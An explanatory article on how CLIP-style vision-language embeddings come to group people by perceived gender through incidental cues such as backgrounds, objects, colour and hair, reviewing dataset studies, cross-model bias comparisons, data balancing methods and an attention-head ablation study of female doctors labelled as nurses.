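# How CLIP-style embeddings group people by gender through incidental cues

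## What CLIP-style embeddings are and what a gendered grouping is

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a method for training two neural networks together, one for images and one for text. OpenAI released it in January 2021. Each network, called an encoder, turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a point in a space with that many dimensions (between 512 and 1,024 in OpenAI's models). The two encoders share one space, where a photograph of a dog and the sentence "a photo of a dog" should be close together. Here, "CLIP-style models" means CLIP and later models built on the same principle, such as OpenCLIP, SigLIP and CoCa.

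People use these embeddings to search image collections, sort pictures into categories, and serve as the visual part of larger systems such as chatbots that accept images. In the shared space, photographs of men and photographs of women often lie in different regions. This separation comes partly from how the people look and partly from whatever else tends to be in the picture, such as a sports field or the general colour of the scene, and the two sources are hard to tell apart.

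### Training on matched pairs

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images and their captions collected from the internet. The captions are the only supervision; nobody sorted the images into categories by hand. Training runs in batches of 32,768 pairs. The encoders embed every image and caption in the batch, and the program scales each embedding to length 1 and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A batch yields more than a billion similarities, of which only 32,768 are between an image and its own caption. Training adjusts both encoders to raise those similarities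 and lower the rest.

Write $s_{ik}$ for the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $k$, and $N$ for the number of pairs in the batch. The contrastive loss, the quantity that training makes as small as it can, is then

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}} + \ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s_{ki}/\tau}}\right].$$

The left-hand fraction compares one image with all the captions, and it approaches 1 when the image's own caption outscores the others. The right-hand fraction compares one caption with all the images. The temperature $\tau$, which the model learns during training, controls how much differences in similarity matter. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and did not let it fall below 0.01. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.25 to a single rival. The right caption gets 67%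 of the total at a temperature of 0.07 and over 99% at 0.01. A cue that shifts a similarity by a few hundredths can therefore decide the outcome.

(SigLIP replaces the competition within the batch with a separate yes-or-no judgement on each pair, and CoCa adds training in caption writing. The pull between matching images and captions is common to all of them.)

### Why incidental details get in

The loss contains no term for objects, people or gender. It rewards anything in an image that helps to pick out the right caption. There is an exact version of this statement, which Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, restate from earlier work. For very large batches, the loss reaches its minimum when the score of an image $x$ and a text $y$ equals their pointwise mutual information, up to a constant:

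$$\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = \ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}.$$

In words, the ideal score is the logarithm of how many times likelier the caption becomes once one has seen the image.

In a hypothetical training set, a tie is visible in 10% of all images but in 40% of those whose caption contains the word "executive". Seeing a tie then makes the word four times as likely. If the tie were the only thing visible, the ideal score for "executive" would be ln 4, about 1.39 above the score for an uninformative image. This is true whether or not ties have anything to do with running a company. A detail stops affecting the ideal score only when the rest of the image makes it redundant.

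Real encoders fall short of this ideal because the optimisation is imperfect and a list of a few hundred numbers can hold only limited information. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) surveys evidence that neural networks favour simple patterns, such as a background, over intricate ones, such as an object's identity, even when both predict the answer equally well. Its formal argument is about classifiers trained on category labels, so it applies only by analogy to which details a contrastively trained encoder keeps, though the analogy seems fair.

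Captions make this problem worse for images of people. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images used to train several OpenCLIP models. They point out that the captions describe the image as a whole and do not single out individuals, and that only 17% of the images with people show both men and women. When an image shows people, each caption word is therefore usually paired with only one gender, along with those people's clothes and surroundings, and the training signal does not separate them.

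### Classification and retrieval

To classify an image with a trained model, one writes a sentence for each candidate class, typically "A photo of a {label}.", embeds the sentences and the image, and picks the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no further training or labelled examples. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, the best model of Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way, matching ResNet-50, an older network trained on ImageNet's own 1.28 million labelled images.

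The method always chooses one of the listed classes, even if none fits the image. Radford and colleagues used it to classify face photographs with a list that mixed demographic labels with crime-related words and names of animals. It put 35.0% of the children aged three to nine in a crime-related or animal class. Adding the class "child" reduced this to 4.3%, although the photographs and their embeddings hadn't changed.

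In retrieval, one embeds a text query, ranks a collection of images by their cosine similarity to it, and returns the top *k*.

### Two hundred photographs

A gendered grouping is a set of embeddings that lie close together and contain a far higher share of one perceived gender than the data as a whole. Perceived gender is the label for the person in the picture, usually "man" or "woman", taken from annotators or captions. A grouping that fits this definition counts as gendered regardless of what caused it.

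Take 200 photographs, half of men and half of women. A hundred are sports scenes, showing 80 men and 20 women. The other hundred are indoor scenes, showing 20 men and 80 women. A clustering program (one that sorts embeddings into groups by closeness, without any labels) divides them into clusters A and B. Now compare two imaginary models:

| | Sports, men | Sports, women | Indoors, men | Indoors, women |
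|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Cluster A, scene model | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Cluster A, gender model | 64 | 4 | 16 | 16 |

With the scene model, the clusters split entirely by scene. If A is labelled the men's cluster and B the women's, the clusters match gender for 160 of the 200 photographs, or 80%. Within each scene, however, gender makes no difference to the cluster, since every sports photograph is in A whether it shows a man or a woman. With the gender model, A again holds 80 men and 20 women, so the agreement is also 80%. But here 80% of the men and 20% of the women fall in A in both scenes, so the scene itself makes no difference.

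Both versions of cluster A are gendered groupings with the same headline figure. Only comparing men and women within the same scene can tell the two versions apart. Even that comparison is not conclusive with real photographs, since the men and women on a sports field may still differ in pose or distance from the camera.

The scene here is a spurious attribute, a feature that correlates with perceived gender in the data but is irrelevant to the question put to the model. The grass, for example, is irrelevant to which of these people is a doctor. This example is only slightly simplified. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "gender artifact" for any visual cue that correlates with gender, and describes many photographs of men on grassy sports fields and many close-ups of women.

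Researchers disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. In statistics the word means that the link is not causal, but *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found only 12 that relied on causality. The papers more often objected that a correlation would fail on new data (126 papers) or was irrelevant to the task (104). Some called it harmful (80) or said that a human would not use it (53). A correlation can be spurious by one of these criteria and not by another. For example, a link between men and sports fields may well hold in next year's photographs but be irrelevant to finding doctors. The definition above is based on relevance, so the same feature can be spurious for one question and not for another.

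### Three relations

Any gendered result may involve three relations: gender correlates with a cue, the cue affects the output, and gender itself affects the output.

```
                    goes with           moves
perceived gender  ------------>  cue  --------->  output
        |                                            ^
        |                   moves                    |
        +--------------------------------------------+
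```

*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) draws this as a causal graph for a study that perturbs backgrounds and objects to test gender bias scores. In the example, the scene model has the whole upper path and no lower arrow. The gender model has only the lower arrow, although men are still associated with sports in the photographs.

"Goes with" is a weaker claim than "moves". It describes a pattern in a collection of pictures, which may come from who took them or which ones a search engine returned. "Moves" is a causal claim, which a researcher can test by changing the picture and running the model again. A correlation that is spurious in the world can therefore still have a real effect inside a model.

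The distinction matters for MaxSkew@k, a common score for gender imbalance in retrieval. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, define it as the largest value, over the groups $g$, of

$$\ln\frac{\text{share of } g \text{ among the top } k \text{ images}}{\text{share of } g \text{ in the whole collection}},$$

and average it over many queries that do not mention gender. Suppose the query is "a photo of a doctor", the collection is half men and half women, and the top 100 contains 64 men. For men the value is ln(0.64/0.5), about 0.25. For women it is ln(0.36/0.5), about −0.33. The larger of the two is 0.25, and that is the MaxSkew@100. A perfectly even result scores 0 and an all-male or all-female one scores ln 2, about 0.69. The score does not record which gender is ahead.

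If the scene model returns exactly the 100 sports photographs for the query "people playing sport", 80 of the results are of men. MaxSkew@100 is then ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, nearly double the score in the doctor example. The model does not use gender to rank the photographs, and every photograph it returns is a correct answer.

### Hair, clothes and the labels themselves

Hair is harder to classify as a cue than a sports field, because hairstyle is part of how people present gender. In *Fairness through Feedback*, Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025) distinguish sex, which is biological, from gender, which is how people identify, and from gender expression, which is how people present themselves to others. Gender expression includes makeup, hairstyle and clothing, and an observer looking at a photograph has little else to judge gender by.

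Whether these cues count as spurious therefore depends on the task. Long hair is irrelevant to a search for doctors, but it is part of the query in a search for "a woman with long hair". One of Radford and colleagues' tests falls between these cases. They gave CLIP official photographs of members of the US Congress and a general set of image labels, and labels such as "brown hair" and "blonde" came up significantly more often for women. When they lowered the threshold for accepting a label, the labels typical of men shifted towards "suit", "tie" and "necktie". These labels may all be accurate, but they are an odd summary of what matters about a legislator, and they differ by gender.

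This complicates the diagram's lower arrow. A model receives only pixels, so "gender itself" can affect the output only through visible signs, and someone has to decide which signs count as gender and which as cues. The same problem affects gender labels. Girrbach and colleagues found that their automatic labeller sometimes assigned a gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden. If a study treats clothing as a cue but takes its labels from such a system, it is comparing clothing with gender labels that are partly based on clothing.

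Nearly all the data in this field use two gender labels, and nearly all of those labels record an observer's perception. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2023) note in *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* that annotators' own bias is unavoidable unless the people pictured state their gender themselves. People in photographs from the web have hardly ever had the chance to do so. Non-binary people are either missing from such data or mislabelled. Trans people may also be mislabelled, as may anyone whose presentation runs against expectation. Quaresmini and Zanotti cite a 2019 test of four commercial face-analysis services, which on average correctly classified the gender of 98.3% of women and 97.6% of men in photographs tagged with those words, but only 87.3% of trans women and 70.5% of trans men. None of the services could return a non-binary label.

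## Gender cues in the photographs: COCO, OpenImages and LAION-400M

Without using CLIP, Meister and colleagues measured how closely the contents of photographs are associated with perceived gender in two datasets widely used in computer vision: COCO (Common Objects in Context), which consists of everyday photographs with five captions each, and Google's OpenImages. They mainly used a ResNet-50, an image classifier with no text encoder. Their results therefore describe the photographs, and apply to CLIP only to the extent that its training images resemble them.

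### Covering up the person

The researchers trained the classifier to tell images labelled "female" from images labelled "male". They then altered the images, for example by covering the person, trained a new classifier on the altered versions and tested it on images with the same alteration. Any remaining success must come from what is still visible. In COCO, an image counted as male if at least two of its five captions contained a word such as "man" or "boy", and the researchers dropped images whose captions mentioned both genders. For OpenImages, they used annotators' labels.

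They report the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The classifier gives every image a score, higher for "female", and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen female-labelled image scores higher than a randomly chosen male-labelled one. Random guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. A classifier can't raise its AUC by favouring the larger group, which matters here because 69.2% of the COCO images and 62.9% of the OpenImages images are labelled male.

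| What the classifier received | AUC, COCO | AUC, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 93.4% | 81.1% |
| Person only, background blacked out | 92.7% | – |
| Background, with the person as a black silhouette | 79.6% | – |
| List of the objects present | 75.4% | 63.3% |
| White silhouette on black | 74.8% | – |
| Background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% | 63.1% |
| White rectangle on black | 58.0% | 62.2% |
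| Average red, green and blue values | 58.0% | 59.1% |

(For the object list and the average colour, the researchers used logistic regression, which just adds up weighted inputs.)

When a rectangle covers the person, the classifier still ranks about seven in ten pairs correctly. Blacking out the background instead lowers its score by only 0.7 points. The background therefore holds a good deal of information about gender, but nearly all of it is redundant once the person is visible. This redundancy is reassuring only for a model whose task is to recognise gender. When a model matches a photograph to a caption about an athlete or an executive, the sports field or office still helps it pick the right text.

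Some of the background signal is specific to one collection. With the person covered, a classifier trained on COCO reached 60.7% on OpenImages, and one trained on OpenImages reached 57.9% on COCO. Both figures are above chance, but each classifier scored higher on the collection it was trained on.

### Skateboards, hair driers and distance from the camera

COCO annotates 80 kinds of object. In the regression on these annotations, the strongest predictors of "male" included the skateboard, tie and snowboard, while the hair drier, handbag and teddy bear predicted "female". The signal extends beyond a few strongly gendered objects. The 14 most gendered objects gave an AUC of 72.1%, but 30 objects picked at random still gave 66.8%, and ten picked at random gave 58.0%.

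People labelled female also take up more of the image, 18% of its area on average compared with 13% for people labelled male, so even a blank rectangle carries some information about gender. A classifier given the positions of 17 body points, such as elbows and knees, reached 64.8%. When the researchers scaled every figure to the same size and centred it to isolate the pose, the classifier reached 58.0%. The figures that scored as most male were small and in action, while those that scored as most female were large and standing still. The person's position in the picture made almost no difference (51.5%).

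Colour is the least expected of these cues. COCO images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, too small for anyone to recognise an object, still gave an AUC of 59.2%. In greyscale, the AUC had already dropped to 51.9% at 28 by 28 pixels, so the result for the smaller images must have depended on colour. Meister and colleagues suggest that the colour difference comes from the sports fields and close-ups mentioned earlier, and from the lighter skin of the women in the close-ups, but they did not test this explanation separately. An AUC of 58% or 59% is useless for judging any single photograph, but it shows that the two groups of images differ systematically even in average colour.

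### Deleting gender from the pixels

Several earlier methods were designed to make models fair by removing gender information. Meister and colleagues examined an adversarial method in which one network is trained to delete pixels so that a second cannot predict gender from what remains. Of the deleted pixels, 76.8% were in the background and only 23.2% were on people. The method deleted about a fifth of the background on average, and the objects it affected most often were giraffes, trains, elephants, buses and horses.

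The 76.8% is less striking than it sounds, because most of a typical photograph is background and deleting pixels at random would also take most of them from there. The loss of a fifth of the background is more serious, because the background includes objects, such as buses, that a model may have to recognise. The paper concludes that removing gender cues from such datasets is "largely infeasible". It recommends that developers let models take gender into account explicitly and report results separately for each group. It tests only one removal method, but the table above supports the general point that there are so many partly overlapping cues that hiding one leaves others in place. The paper also stresses that a cue's presence in a dataset does not prove that a later model will use it, or that anyone will be harmed if it does.

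### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

Annotators wrote COCO's captions to describe the images, whereas CLIP-style models learn from whatever text appeared with images on web pages. OpenAI keeps its training pairs private, so researchers use LAION-400M instead.

Girrbach and colleagues worked with the 375.7 million pairs whose images they could still download in September 2022. A detection program, YOLO11, drew 276.8 million boxes around people. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels become unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. They had three multimodal language models (chatbot-style models that accept images) sort a sample of 3 million boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". They picked 100,000 training examples from the boxes that all three models labelled the same way,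 though two matching labels could suffice for the rare "mixed" category. A SigLIP model fine-tuned on these examples labelled the rest.

Two people checked the labels on 648 images. They found no case where the classifier had labelled a man female or a woman male, and disagreed with it only about people they considered unclear or mixed. In a separate check of the boxes alone, 82.5% of 200 images were entirely correct. The classifier is a CLIP-style model, so it may rely on the same cues as the models whose bias the labels help to measure. Given the human check, this probably matters little for clearly visible people. It is more of a concern for half-hidden people, whose gender the classifier sometimes inferred from clothing.

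About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women, so the imbalance in numbers is moderate. The differences in content are larger:

- **Crime:** With captions that contain any of 63 crime-related words, such as "burglar" or "fraud", men appear 57% more often than their overall share would predict.
- **Tone:** Leaving aside captions with a neutral score, 33% of the captions for images of men are negative in tone, against 21% for women.
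- **Topics:** Sports come up more often for men, and culture, archaeology and traditional music for women. Ice hockey, auto racing and management are among the typical topics for men whom the labeller classed as White. For White women they include beauty pageants, pregnancy and flowers, but also surfing and BMX.

The topics come from descriptions of each person that a model generated, not from the original captions, so they may partly reflect that model's tendencies. The crime and tone figures are based on the original web text used to train OpenCLIP.

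### How well the counts predict CLIP's associations

With these labels, Girrbach and colleagues could compare the data with a model trained on it. For a word $c$, such as "sailor", they took all images whose caption contains the word and that show only women or only men, and computed the share showing women. They then compared the word's embedding with a set $F$ of images of women and a set $M$ of images of men. Let $\bar{s}_F$ and $\bar{s}_M$ be its average cosine similarity to each set, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of its similarities to all the images together. The model's bias for the word is

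$$d(c)=\frac{\bar{s}_F-\bar{s}_M}{\sigma}.$$

If $d(c)$ is positive, the embedding of the word is on average more similar to the images of women.

They did this for 2,261 words for social roles and occupations, and fitted a straight line that predicts $d(c)$ from the share of women in the data. When the images in $F$ and $M$ come from LAION-400M itself, the fit has an $R^2$ of 0.71, so the line accounts for 71% of the variation between words. With two outside sets of images, $R^2$ is 0.57 and 0.64. The paper concludes that the share of women in the data accounts for 60–70% of the model's gender bias. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models, and fitting curves instead of a straight line explained only one to three percentage points more of the variation.

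This is strong evidence that the model's associations follow the data, but it doesn't show that balancing the data would remove 60–70% of the bias. $R^2$ measures how well the counts predict which words lean towards women and which towards men. It would be the same if every $d(c)$ were twice as large, so it doesn't measure the size of the bias.

The figure also does not separate incidental cues from the person's appearance. "Sailor" could lie close to photographs of men because of the faces, or because of decks and uniforms. Backgrounds cannot be the whole explanation, because the fit is still at least 0.57 on an outside set of face pictures, which show little of a scene. However, face pictures still include cues such as hair.

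### Training data and model size

If the data matter this much, models with different training data should differ in bias even when they are otherwise alike. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M and on the larger LAION-2B, each in a small and a large version (ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14). It used zero-shot classification on 10,954 face portraits from FairFace and 4,934 pictures of people in scenes from PATA. One test used crime-related and non-human terms as candidate labels, and two others used adjectives for warmth and for assertiveness, respectively.

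Their gender score is the relative gap between men and women in how often a label comes up. If a model calls 12% of one group criminal and 8% of the other, the score is 0.04/0.08, or 0.5. (They call it Max Skew, but it is not the MaxSkew@k used for retrieval.) Averaging their scores over the three tests gives:

| Model | Training pairs | FairFace | PATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 400M, private | 0.46 | 0.48 |
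| CLIP, large | 400M, private | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| OpenCLIP, small | LAION-400M | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, large | LAION-400M | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| OpenCLIP, small | LAION-2B | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP, large | LAION-2B | 1.21 | 0.57 |

The larger CLIP model has less gender skew than the smaller one on both FairFace and PATA, but the larger OpenCLIP models have more in three of four comparisons, so model size has no consistent effect. At equal model size and 400 million pairs, OpenCLIP is more skewed than CLIP in three of four comparisons, and by a wide margin for the large models. These results contradict the abstract, which credits LAION with better gender fairness. Increasing the LAION data from 400 million to 2 billion pairs raises the skew on FairFace but lowers it on PATA, contrary to the paper's claim that more LAION data uniformly increases bias.

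These scores are fragile because the averages depend mostly on the crime test, and crime labels are rare. The large LAION-400M model applied them to about 3% of the FairFace portraits. Its gender score of 2.18 corresponds to roughly 1.4% of one gender and 4.6% of the other. Each row also covers only one model, so it is unknown how much the scores would change with a second training run.

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, tested 131 models for associations with pleasant and unpleasant concepts. The choice of dataset predicted the strength of these associations, while architecture, model size and the number of training pairs had no significant effect. Models trained on DFN, a dataset filtered for quality by a neural network, showed the strongest associations. But the analysis pools tests about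 gender, race and age with tests of whether models associate flowers with pleasantness more than insects. A model that has learned the ordinary connotations of flowers and insects counts as more biased, so the DFN result is not specific to gender.

Models trained on DFN do better on a test that has correct answers. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models on classifying people in celebrity photographs as blond or not, and recorded accuracy for the combination of gender and hair colour with the worst results, typically blond men. Models trained on DFN-5B, the largest DFN collection, had the highest average worst-group accuracy, 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy correlated with dataset size (0.57) and somewhat less with model size (0.48). When only model size varied, the larger model did worse in 16 of 26 comparisons.

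The paper's headline gain from careful data selection, up to 25 points, comes from a different test, which uses cars against misleading backgrounds. On the hair test, the same two collections score almost the same, at 78.0% and 77.7%. The two surveys are compatible, because a model can recognise blond men well and still associate women with pleasant words. In both surveys, model size is a poor guide to bias, and neither shows what a better dataset would look like.

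### Balancing the data

The simplest proposal is to use equal numbers of men and women. When Meister and colleagues repeated their experiments on such a balanced set, the AUC barely changed, going from 93.4% to 93.3% for whole photographs and from 70.7% to 69.4% with a rectangle over the person. This is to be expected, because discarding some of the men's photographs at random evens out the numbers but doesn't change how often the remaining men are on sports fields.

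A more ambitious approach also balances what the photographs contain. *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (2024) writes the goal as $p(a\mid g)=p(a)$, meaning that an attribute $a$, such as a sports field, should be equally common in every group $g$. In the earlier example of 200 photographs, one could keep 20 men and 20 women from each scene, which would make scene and gender independent but require discarding 120 photographs. But if the men on the sports field are running and the women are standing, and nobody has labelled pose, that difference remains. Combinations of attributes may also remain unbalanced even when each attribute is balanced separately. The paper instead proposes masking the people in existing photographs and having an image generator fill the gap, so that the surroundings no longer depend on the group.

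Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, tested balancing on CLIP-style models directly, training more than 150 of them. Their algorithm assigns each image–text pair a weight $q$ and then samples pairs according to the weights. Let $s$ be 1 if the pair shows or mentions a woman and 0 otherwise, let $y$ be 1 if it involves a given occupation, and let $\pi$ be the desired share of women. The weights must satisfy

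$$\left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)]\right|\le\epsilon_R \quad\text{and}\quad \left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)\,y]\right|\le\epsilon_D,$$

where $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_D$ are small tolerances. The first condition fixes the overall share of women and the second removes the link between gender and the occupation. Suppose 80 pairs about nurses involve women and 20 involve men, and $\pi$ is 0.5. With equal weights, the sum behind the second condition is 80 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.5 = 30. Giving the women's pairs a quarter of the men's weight brings it to zero. In practice the algorithm had to discard only about 10% of the data.

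Balancing reduced gender bias in an experiment where the researchers trained two SigLIP models on 10 billion examples, one with balancing and one without. They showed each model a random image of a man and one of a woman and had it choose the likelier nurse, pilot and so on. The score is the difference between the probabilities of choosing the man and the woman, for the occupation where it is largest. On FairFace, the score was 38.8 percentage points without balancing and 29.9 with it, so the split between genders for that occupation went from 69–31 to 65–35. The score fell from 38.2 to 33.7 on UTKFace, another set of faces, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on MIAP, whose photographs show more than faces. Across the three datasets, the relative reductions ranged from 12% to 28%. The researchers call balancing "insufficient" on its own.

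The researchers had foreseen one reason why balancing gender and occupation might not be enough. A model may associate pilots with men even if the two are unrelated in the data, because cockpits look like machines and machines are associated with men elsewhere. So they also tried removing the link between gender and a list of such intermediate concepts, including "computer" and "briefcase". For occupations, this gave worse results than balancing gender and occupation alone, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once. It did reduce the tendency to favor "man" over "woman", or the reverse, for images that give no evidence of either.

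Switching to balanced data for only the last 10% of training corrected much of that general preference. The associations with occupations changed gradually, in proportion to how long the model had trained on balanced data, so Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend balancing from the start.

Balancing did little harm to model quality. It removed a disproportionate number of images with people, which improved classification on benchmarks that contain few people and worsened retrieval on COCO and Flickr, two collections of captioned photos. In the SigLIP experiment, where the researchers had also filtered out badly matching image-text pairs, classification and retrieval both improved slightly. The models' ability to tell "man" from "woman" showed no statistically significant change.

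Even a balanced training set might not bring these scores to zero. If the men in the MIAP photographs are outdoors more often than the women, a model that matches people to occupations by surroundings alone will still score men higher, on average, for outdoor jobs.

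## Female doctors labelled as nurses: tracing the error to parts of the image encoder

When a CLIP-style model picks an occupation for someone in a photograph, perceived gender can count for more than anything the person is doing. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, measured this effect in a CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, and then searched for the parts of the image encoder that produce it. They used 25,416 photographs from FACET, a benchmark with labels for occupation, perceived gender and apparent age. The model had to choose among 42 occupations and was right 64.3% of the time. For doctors and nurses it chose as follows:

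| People shown | Labelled "doctor" | Labelled "nurse" |
|---|---|---|
| Male doctors | 37.2% | 39.4% |
| Female doctors | 13.4% | 78.2% |
| Male nurses | 20.1% | 44.9% |
| Female nurses | 3.1% | 83.1% |

The model labelled female doctors as nurses twice as often as it did male doctors, and almost as often as it did female nurses. The share of "nurse" labels differed by about 5 percentage points between the two occupations and by almost 40 between the genders.

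Many photographs of people in scrubs probably don't show whether they are doctors or nurses. Gender is then the best remaining evidence, and a model trained to match captions will use it if "nurse" mostly accompanies pictures of women. Consistent with this, among the doctors the model did not label as nurses, it classified about 61.5% of both men and women correctly, so the whole gender gap for doctors comes from the "nurse" label.

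### Cramér's V

To compare occupations, Yasser and colleagues made a table for each one, with a row for each gender and a column for each label the model assigned. Let $O_{gk}$ be the number of people of gender $g$ who received label $k$, and $E_{gk}$ the number one would expect if gender made no difference (the row total times the column total, divided by the number of people $N$). Cramér's V is

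$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N\,(\min(G,K)-1)}},\qquad \chi^2=\sum_{g,k}\frac{(O_{gk}-E_{gk})^2}{E_{gk}},$$

where $G$ and $K$ are the numbers of rows and columns. With two genders the bracket equals 1. V is 0 if men and women receive the labels in the same proportions, and 1 if the label always reveals the gender.

V was highest for nurses (0.450) and doctors (0.399). For doctors, it is still 0.39 when all labels except "nurse" are merged into one column. V was lower for laborers (0.298), craftsmen (0.279) and ballplayers (0.255). Among ballplayers, the model labelled 30.0% of the women as tennis players but only 3.4% of the men. The difference between men and women was statistically significant in 19 of the 42 occupations after correcting for the 42 tests. The tests exclude non-binary people because only 55 photographs carry that label.

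The gender of the person in a photograph can also affect how well these models recognise objects. Hall, Gustafson and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities*, tested CLIP and two systems built on it, one that locates objects and one that labels every pixel. They compared how well each recognised 408 kinds of things in photographs of men and in photographs of women. All three recognised neckties better in photographs of men. Averaged over all the objects, the gap was close to zero, because the models recognised some objects better in photographs of men and others better in photographs of women. Part of the necktie gap came from labelling errors. Annotators had marked halter swimsuits, which tie at the neck, as neckties, so a model that recognised only real neckties scored worse on photographs of women.

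### An embedding as a sum of parts

Hall and colleagues measured only what the models put out. To look inside the encoder, Yasser and colleagues used a method from Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. The encoder is a vision transformer. It cuts the picture into 256 small squares and processes them in 24 layers, each of which contains 16 attention heads. A head collects information from the squares, giving some more weight than others depending on the picture, and adds the result to a running total. After the last layer, the encoder converts the total into the embedding. The embedding $m$ is therefore a sum:

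$$m=c_0+\sum_{h=1}^{384}c_h+\sum_{l=1}^{24}b_l.$$

Here $c_h$ is the contribution of head $h$, $b_l$ is the contribution of the other component in layer $l$ (a small ordinary network), and $c_0$ is a starting value. Each contribution is a vector in the space that images and texts share, so one can compare it with a text in the same way as a whole embedding. If we ignore the final scaling to length 1, the score for "nurse" also splits into 384 head scores and a remainder.

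Most of these terms hardly matter. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the contributions of all but the last four attention layers with constants and lost little accuracy on ImageNet. However, the sum covers only what each head adds directly, and leaves out how early heads change what later heads receive.

### Choosing the suspects

Yasser and colleagues made a reference text embedding for each occupation and each gender by averaging the embeddings of five phrases. The phrases for "female" were "Female person", "Woman", "Feminine face", "Female individual" and "She". For every head and occupation, they averaged the head's contribution over all photographs of that occupation and computed the cosine similarity between that average and the references.

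A head became a suspect if it passed two thresholds for at least one occupation. First, its similarity to the closest gender reference had to exceed its similarity to the next closest by a minimum amount, which excluded heads that responded equally to every gender text. Second, its similarity to the occupation, whether positive or negative, had to reach a minimum size. The paper describes a suspect as a head that is closer to a gender than to the occupation, but the thresholds don't require that.

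This step cannot establish bias, because it averages over men and women together. If most of the nurses in the photographs are women, a head that simply detects women will have an average output close to "female" for nurses. Only the ablation test below checks whether the head's output changes the label for men and women in the same job.

A second check used TextSpan, Gandelsman and colleagues' algorithm for describing a head in words. It takes a head's contributions $c_k$ for many images and a long list of texts with embeddings $r_j$. It picks the text for which the product $\langle r_j,c_k\rangle$ varies most from image to image, and then removes that text's direction $r$ from every contribution:

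$$c_k\leftarrow c_k-\frac{\langle c_k,r\rangle}{\langle r,r\rangle}\,r.$$

It removes the same direction from the remaining texts and repeats the search, so each new text accounts for variation that the earlier ones missed. Many heads have a recognisable speciality. In the ViT-L/14, one head's top texts all name letters of the alphabet, and another's are about the number of people or things in the picture.

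The original list had about 3,500 general descriptions, such as "Urban subway station". Yasser and colleagues added their 42 occupations and six gender and age references, then kept the top 20 texts for each head, so a gender text had to outrank thousands of others to be included.

### Replacing a head's output with its average

Mean ablation tests whether a head affects the classification. Researchers replace the head's contribution to each image's embedding with its average contribution over all images, then classify the images again. The head now adds the same vector to every embedding, so it no longer contributes information specific to any image.

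Suppose that, without one attention head, "doctor" scores 0.010 higher than "nurse" for every picture of a doctor. The head shifts the balance by 0.015 towards "nurse" when the picture shows a woman and by 0.005 towards "doctor" when it shows a man, so the model labels the women as nurses and the men as doctors. With equal numbers of women and men, the head's average effect is a shift of 0.005 towards "nurse". Applying that average shift to every picture instead leaves "doctor" ahead by 0.005 for both women and men.

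The search found four gender heads, two in layer 21 and one each in layers 22 and 23, the last layer. Replacing all four lowered the model's overall V from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy by 0.42 percentage points, or about 107 more photographs labelled correctly. As a control, the researchers replaced four random heads from the same layers, ten times. On average this left V at 0.381, with a standard deviation of 0.002, and slightly lowered accuracy. So the drop in V doesn't come from replacing just any four late heads.

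The drop is still small. The paper calls a reduction of 5% "huge", which would be hard to defend. It is also unclear what the overall figure measures. It can't be the average over the 19 significant occupations, because only two of them have a V above 0.3. If it comes from a single table of all the photographs, even a perfect classifier would score above zero, since men and women are not equally common in every occupation.

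The result for doctors is much more impressive:

| Heads replaced | V | Men labelled "nurse" | Women labelled "nurse" | Men labelled "doctor" | Women labelled "doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.399 | 39.4% | 78.2% | 37.2% | 13.4% |
| Layer 23, head 4 | 0.237 | 37.8% | 60.9% | 38.3% | 26.3% |
| All four | 0.212 | 36.7% | 55.3% | 38.3% | 29.6% |

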